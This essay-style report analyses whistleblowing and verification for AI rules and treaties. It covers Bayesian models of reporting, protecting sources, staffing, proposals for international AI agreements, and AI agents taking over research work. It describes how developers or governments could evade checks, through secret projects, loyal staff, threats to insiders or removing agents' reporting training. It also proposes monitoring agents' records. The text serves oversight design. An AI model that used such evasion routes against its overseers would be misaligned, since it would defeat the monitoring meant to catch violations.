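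In a large workforce, removing a shared fear therefore helps more than making each person a little braver. Doubling p to 2 per cent would raise the chance of a report from 52 to 59 per cent, but halving the chance of shared silence to 20 per cent would raise it to 69 per cent. In a ten-person team, where the chance of a report starts at about 6 per cent, doubling p would raise it to 11 per cent and halving the chance of shared silence would raise it only to 8 per cent. A company of thousands should start by cancelling the gagging clause that everyone has signed, while private interviews and individual rewards matter more for a tiny project.

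### How far to change one's mind

Bayes' rule is the standard way to revise a belief given new evidence. The revised belief depends on the starting belief, called the prior, and on how much more or less likely the evidence would be if the company had broken the rules than if it had not.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 companies are violating a rule, so the prior probability of a violation is 20 per cent, and each compliant company has a 5 per cent chance of attracting a false report. If 200 people at each violator know about the violation, and each independently has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it, about 173 of the violators will be reported, along with 40 of the 800 compliant companies. A reported company is therefore a violator about 81 per cent of the time. Only 27 of the other 787 companies are violators, so silence lowers the probability of a violation to about 3 per cent.

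With the 40 per cent chance of shared silence, only 104 of the 200 violators are reported. A report then raises the probability of a violation to about 72 per cent, and silence lowers it only to 11 per cent.

The same report is much weaker evidence if violations are rare. If only 20 of the 1,000 companies are violators, a prior of 2 per cent, there will be about 17 true reports and 49 false ones. A report then raises the probability that a company is a violator to only 26 per cent, even though the people reporting are as honest as before. An inspectorate can estimate the prior by checking a random sample of releases that nobody has complained about.

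| Illustrative case | Chance that a violation produces a report | Suspicion after silence (prior 20%) | Suspicion after a report (prior 20%) | Suspicion after a report (prior 2%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 people, deciding independently | 87% | 3% | 81% | 26% |
| 200 people, 40% chance of shared silence | 52% | 11% | 72% | 17% |
| 10 people, deciding independently | 10% | 19% | 32% | 4% |

When only ten people would know, silence barely lowers the suspicion, from 20 to 19 per cent. Reports are also weaker evidence, because true reports become rare while false ones can still come from anyone in the company.

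Waiting longer may not help. Suppose each of the 200 people has a 1 per cent chance of reporting each year. If they decide independently, a second silent year cuts the suspicion from 3 per cent to about 0.5 per cent. If whatever silenced everyone in the first year still does so in the second, the suspicion falls only from 11 to 10 per cent. When a regulator points to a decade without reports, the reason may just be that people were afraid to report.

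### Sorting the reports

Triage means deciding which reports to examine first. A recipient should consider how soon harm could occur, how bad it would be and how easily someone can check the claim. In the case of the skipped biological-weapons test, the engineer's message names a model, a release record and a week in the computing log. The recipient should examine it before a longer letter that calls the company reckless but contains nothing to check.

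Requiring checkable detail makes a report stronger evidence because it lowers the rate of false reports. If the requirement cut that rate from 5 to 1 per cent without losing any true reports, a report would raise the probability of a violation from 2 per cent to 64 per cent, instead of to 26 per cent. In practice, the requirement would lose some true reports from people who saw only part of the violation, so the recipient should ask them for more detail before closing the file.

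How sure the recipient needs to be depends on what it plans to do. Suppose a week's delay costs a developer $50 million, and releasing the model would do $1 billion of harm on average if the report is true. If a delay would prevent the harm, it is worthwhile whenever the report has more than a 5 per cent chance of being true. A 26 per cent chance is easily enough to justify a week's delay, but far too low for a fine.

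### Checking the claim without exposing the source

The recipient should first make sure the evidence survives. A general order to all developers to keep their test logs for a year would do this without revealing that anyone had complained. One officer should keep the reporter's name in a separate file and take no part in the investigation. That officer should also ask the reporter which questions would give her away, because she knows who can open which records better than any investigator does.

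Investigators then need records that could prove the report wrong as well as right. Suppose the computing log would lack the test in 90 per cent of cases where the report is true. Suppose it would also lack the test in 5 per cent of cases where the report is false, because somebody ran the test on another system. If the test is missing from the log, a 26 per cent suspicion that the report is true rises to about 86 per cent. If the test is there, the suspicion falls to about 4 per cent. The most useful records are those kept by people with no stake in the release, such as an invoice from the outside biologists who graded the model's answers.

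An inspector may also be able to repeat the test. A model's answers usually vary from run to run, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists six causes, including random choices and rounding errors, and proposes a fix for each. If the developer had applied these fixes and kept its settings, an inspector could rerun the recorded test on both versions of the model. If the recorded answers matched the earlier version's word for word and differed from the released version's, that would show that the pass came from the earlier version. Without those preparations, a difference might just be normal variation between runs.

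Interviews work best when investigators see several people separately on the same day, before those people can agree on a story. People who really ran a test should broadly agree on when it happened, which machines they used and who graded the results. Investigators should speak to enough staff that the engineer does not stand out, and should not mention the allegation. A surprise inspection can find what nobody would volunteer, but it alerts the company, so it should usually come last.

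Evidence often remains ambiguous after all this. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that inspectors under a treaty first ask for clarification, then concentrate checks on the suspect site, and then let more people examine the declared code and data. In extreme cases, the inspectorate could demand that a state switch off computing clusters during the investigation. The study also considers partial penalties for ambiguous violations, because a state might otherwise commit several that are each too hard to prove.

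### False reports and the staff to handle them

A rival might send a false report to delay a competitor's release, and a government might send hundreds, as Rotblat foresaw. False reports are also becoming easier to produce. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in a CIA journal, predicts that AI will create a flood of disinformation and noise, and argues that human sources will therefore matter more. If a compliant company's chance of attracting a false report rose from 5 to 25 per cent, a report would raise a 20 per cent prior probability of non-compliance to only about 46 per cent.

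The recipient should start with the easiest check that could refute the claim, and keep the accusation private until independent evidence supports it. Meeting the sender in person, where that is safe, makes it much harder to forge reports in bulk. Penalties should apply only to people who provably lied. An engineer who misread a log and reported it in good faith has used the system as intended, and punishing her would discourage her colleagues from reporting.

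Beri and Baker warn that sifting tips takes enough staff and money. By the staffing estimate they cite, each reviewer at the US Securities and Exchange Commission gets two or three new tips every working day, which would leave little time to understand a computing log.

An AI office might receive far fewer reports but need longer for each. Suppose it gets 300 a year and spends two hours sorting each one, 40 hours checking records for each of 60, and 600 hours on each of ten full investigations. That is 9,000 hours a year, or about six investigators working 1,500 hours each. The team would need someone who can tell a test run from a training run in a log, and someone trained in interviewing. The office would also need a lawyer, a security engineer, an officer to guard reporters' names, and specialists in biology and cybersecurity, so a dozen people seems a sensible minimum. It would have to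 compete for technical staff with the companies it watches.

### Whistleblowers in proposed AI treaties

Proposals for international AI agreements usually combine information from insiders with technical monitoring. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes six "layers" of verification, each of which could in principle check compliance by itself if states fully built it. Three rely on hardware that still needs research: security features inside AI chips, taps on the connections between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews, and national intelligence agencies.

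The study also proposes a way for an employee visiting the inspectorate's office to check her employer's declaration without revealing the company's secrets to inspectors. She uses a computer to read the parts about her own work while a representative of each side watches her, but neither can see the screen. The inspectors then compare the file's digital fingerprint with that of the company's declaration to confirm that she read the same text.

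Insiders can also protect the hardware. A government trying to defeat the chips' security features would probably need specialists, and one academic consulted for the study said the United States has only 100 to 200 hardware security researchers. Perhaps a handful of groups do very good work on attacking chips, and they know one another. An inspectorate could ask most of these researchers to report any suspicious job offer.

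The study rates the effectiveness of whistleblower programmes as unclear, because it depends on how many accomplices a violation needs and how loyal they are. The effectiveness of interviews depends on how well the accomplices can lie. Rewards and asylum could help, but the authors doubt they would overcome a government's determined effort to divide up the work and choose loyal staff.

Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, are more pessimistic. A government could hide a violation from everyone in the whistleblower programme, or let only loyal people know. It could threaten potential whistleblowers or their families, or convince them that it would punish the whole group if anyone spoke. It would make such threats in private, and even an innocent government could not prove it had made none. Harack and colleagues conclude that whistleblower systems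 can be useful in relatively open settings, such as academic research in open societies, but not for checking militaries or secret state projects.

In one possible scheme, each person travels to a neutral place and submits a single yes or no, and the system combines all the answers before anyone sees the total. This would protect individuals well, but one "yes" among 200 answers could be a mistake, and it would give inspectors no building or date to check. A second stage could let anyone who answered "yes" add details, at some extra risk to themselves.

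Combining methods helps most when they fail for different reasons. In an example from Harack and colleagues, a violator has a 20 per cent chance of evading one check and a 5 per cent chance of evading another. If the checks are independent, the chance of evading both is 1 per cent. But a threat that stops people from whistleblowing can also stop them from talking in interviews. In the 200-person example with a 40 per cent chance of shared silence, whistleblowing misses a violation 48 per cent of the time. Suppose that interviews catch half of violations when fear has not silenced everyone, and none when it has. Whistleblowing and interviews together still miss 44 per cent. Replacing the interviews with a power sensor that catches half of violations, whether or not people are afraid, would cut the misses to 24 per cent.

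In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) catalogues 28 ways to check a ban on some AI research, and judges that whistleblowers and intelligence agencies would probably be the most effective at finding secret projects. One reason may be that sensors are no use at a site nobody knows about. Harack and colleagues could still be right to be pessimistic about insiders, because even the most effective method available may work poorly.

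Scher would back up whistleblowers with interviews, search warrants approved by an international judge, and sting operations that offer researchers illegal work. He also wants leaders to tell their own officials to report violations. In 1973, CIA director James Schlesinger ordered all the agency's employees to report activities outside its charter. Scher also suggests that companies could submit regular statements, signed by five or more employees from different divisions, that they are doing no banned research. He concedes that this would not stop a highly competent violator, who could choose who signs.

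The proposals differ on who should be present at an interview. Scher suggests that the researcher's own country might oversee it to prevent misconduct by the inspectors. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls for interviews on neutral ground with guarantees of safety. An official from home would probably silence anyone with something to report, so the states would do better to agree on the questions in advance and keep the official out of the room.

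A treaty's rules on sharing information can also endanger whistleblowers. Under the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the United States and China each run their own verification effort, and the treaty's technical body gives both governments all the information it receives. Unless another clause makes an exception, a Chinese engineer's report about a secret Chinese project would go to Beijing, and an American engineer's to Washington. The treaty should withhold from each government any report about itself that could identify the sender. The paper also notes that making persecution for AI whistleblowing a legal ground for protection abroad may require a supplementary agreement.

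### Fewer people to notice

Any estimate based on the number of witnesses becomes less reliable as AI does more of the research. Until June 2026, OpenAI's AI agents did less work than its human researchers. By mid-August, they did 3.1 eight-hour days of work for each day a human worked, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). In October, each researcher ran agents for the equivalent of 5.7 workdays per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026).

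Which tasks agents do matters more than how much work they do in total. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that, without human help, agents completed 79 per cent of the training-run monitoring tasks researchers gave them, compared with 25 per cent of the tasks that involved writing the code that serves models to users. The engineer in the skipped-test case noticed the gap while tracing a fault through computing logs, and an agent might now do that job. OpenAI's researchers also ask one another for help less often, and one team has reportedly ended its human-staffed support sessions (Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents For More Work*). As a result, people who used to see a colleague's problem by chance will see less of what goes wrong.

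This evidence does not show that the number of human witnesses has fallen. Documented human work on safety and alignment at OpenAI rose by 77 per cent between January and September 2026, partly because the company hired more people. Humans still set research priorities and decide what to release, so someone would know about an order to skip a test. But the company's researchers might accept smaller teams. When OpenAI asked them what they would trade to keep their coding agents for three months, the median answer was 40 per cent of their team's headcount. If a cut of that size reduced 200 witnesses to 120, the chance of a report would fall from 87 to 70 per cent, or from 52 to 42 per cent allowing for shared silence.

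AI agents could also act as witnesses. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests requiring developers to train AI agents that do engineering work to refuse to help with violations and to try to report them. A company could remove this training, but the person who removed it could report that. The detection formula would badly overstate what such agents add, because a thousand copies of one model are likely to share the same blind spots and may be worth little more than one witness. They could also produce many false alarms. If each of the thousand copies had a one in 1,000 chance of making a mistaken report each day, the inspectorate would receive about one a day from that company alone.

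The agents' written records may be more useful than their reports. An inspectorate could require developers to keep these records, and could search them for signs of a skipped test or banned research. Scher argues that closely monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal and ethical objections than closely monitoring employees. But this monitoring works only on computers the inspectorate knows about, and only if the company cannot alter the records.

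Secret projects are the hardest case. Scher points out that most AI research now needs both human experts and computing power, but that once AI can do the research, a violator needs only the computing power. Early experiments may not need much computing power. Scher cites an estimate that developers needed the equivalent of fewer than eight high-end chips to work out around half of the new methods in two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. A handful of people could run experiments on that scale in an ordinary office.

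Testing many of these ideas at full scale still takes a large data centre, with builders, electricians, guards and suppliers. An inspectorate that now recruits informants mainly among researchers should recruit among these workers too, though they would have different things to report. A guard may know that a building is full of undeclared chips, but she is unlikely to know whether anyone skipped a test on the model inside it.
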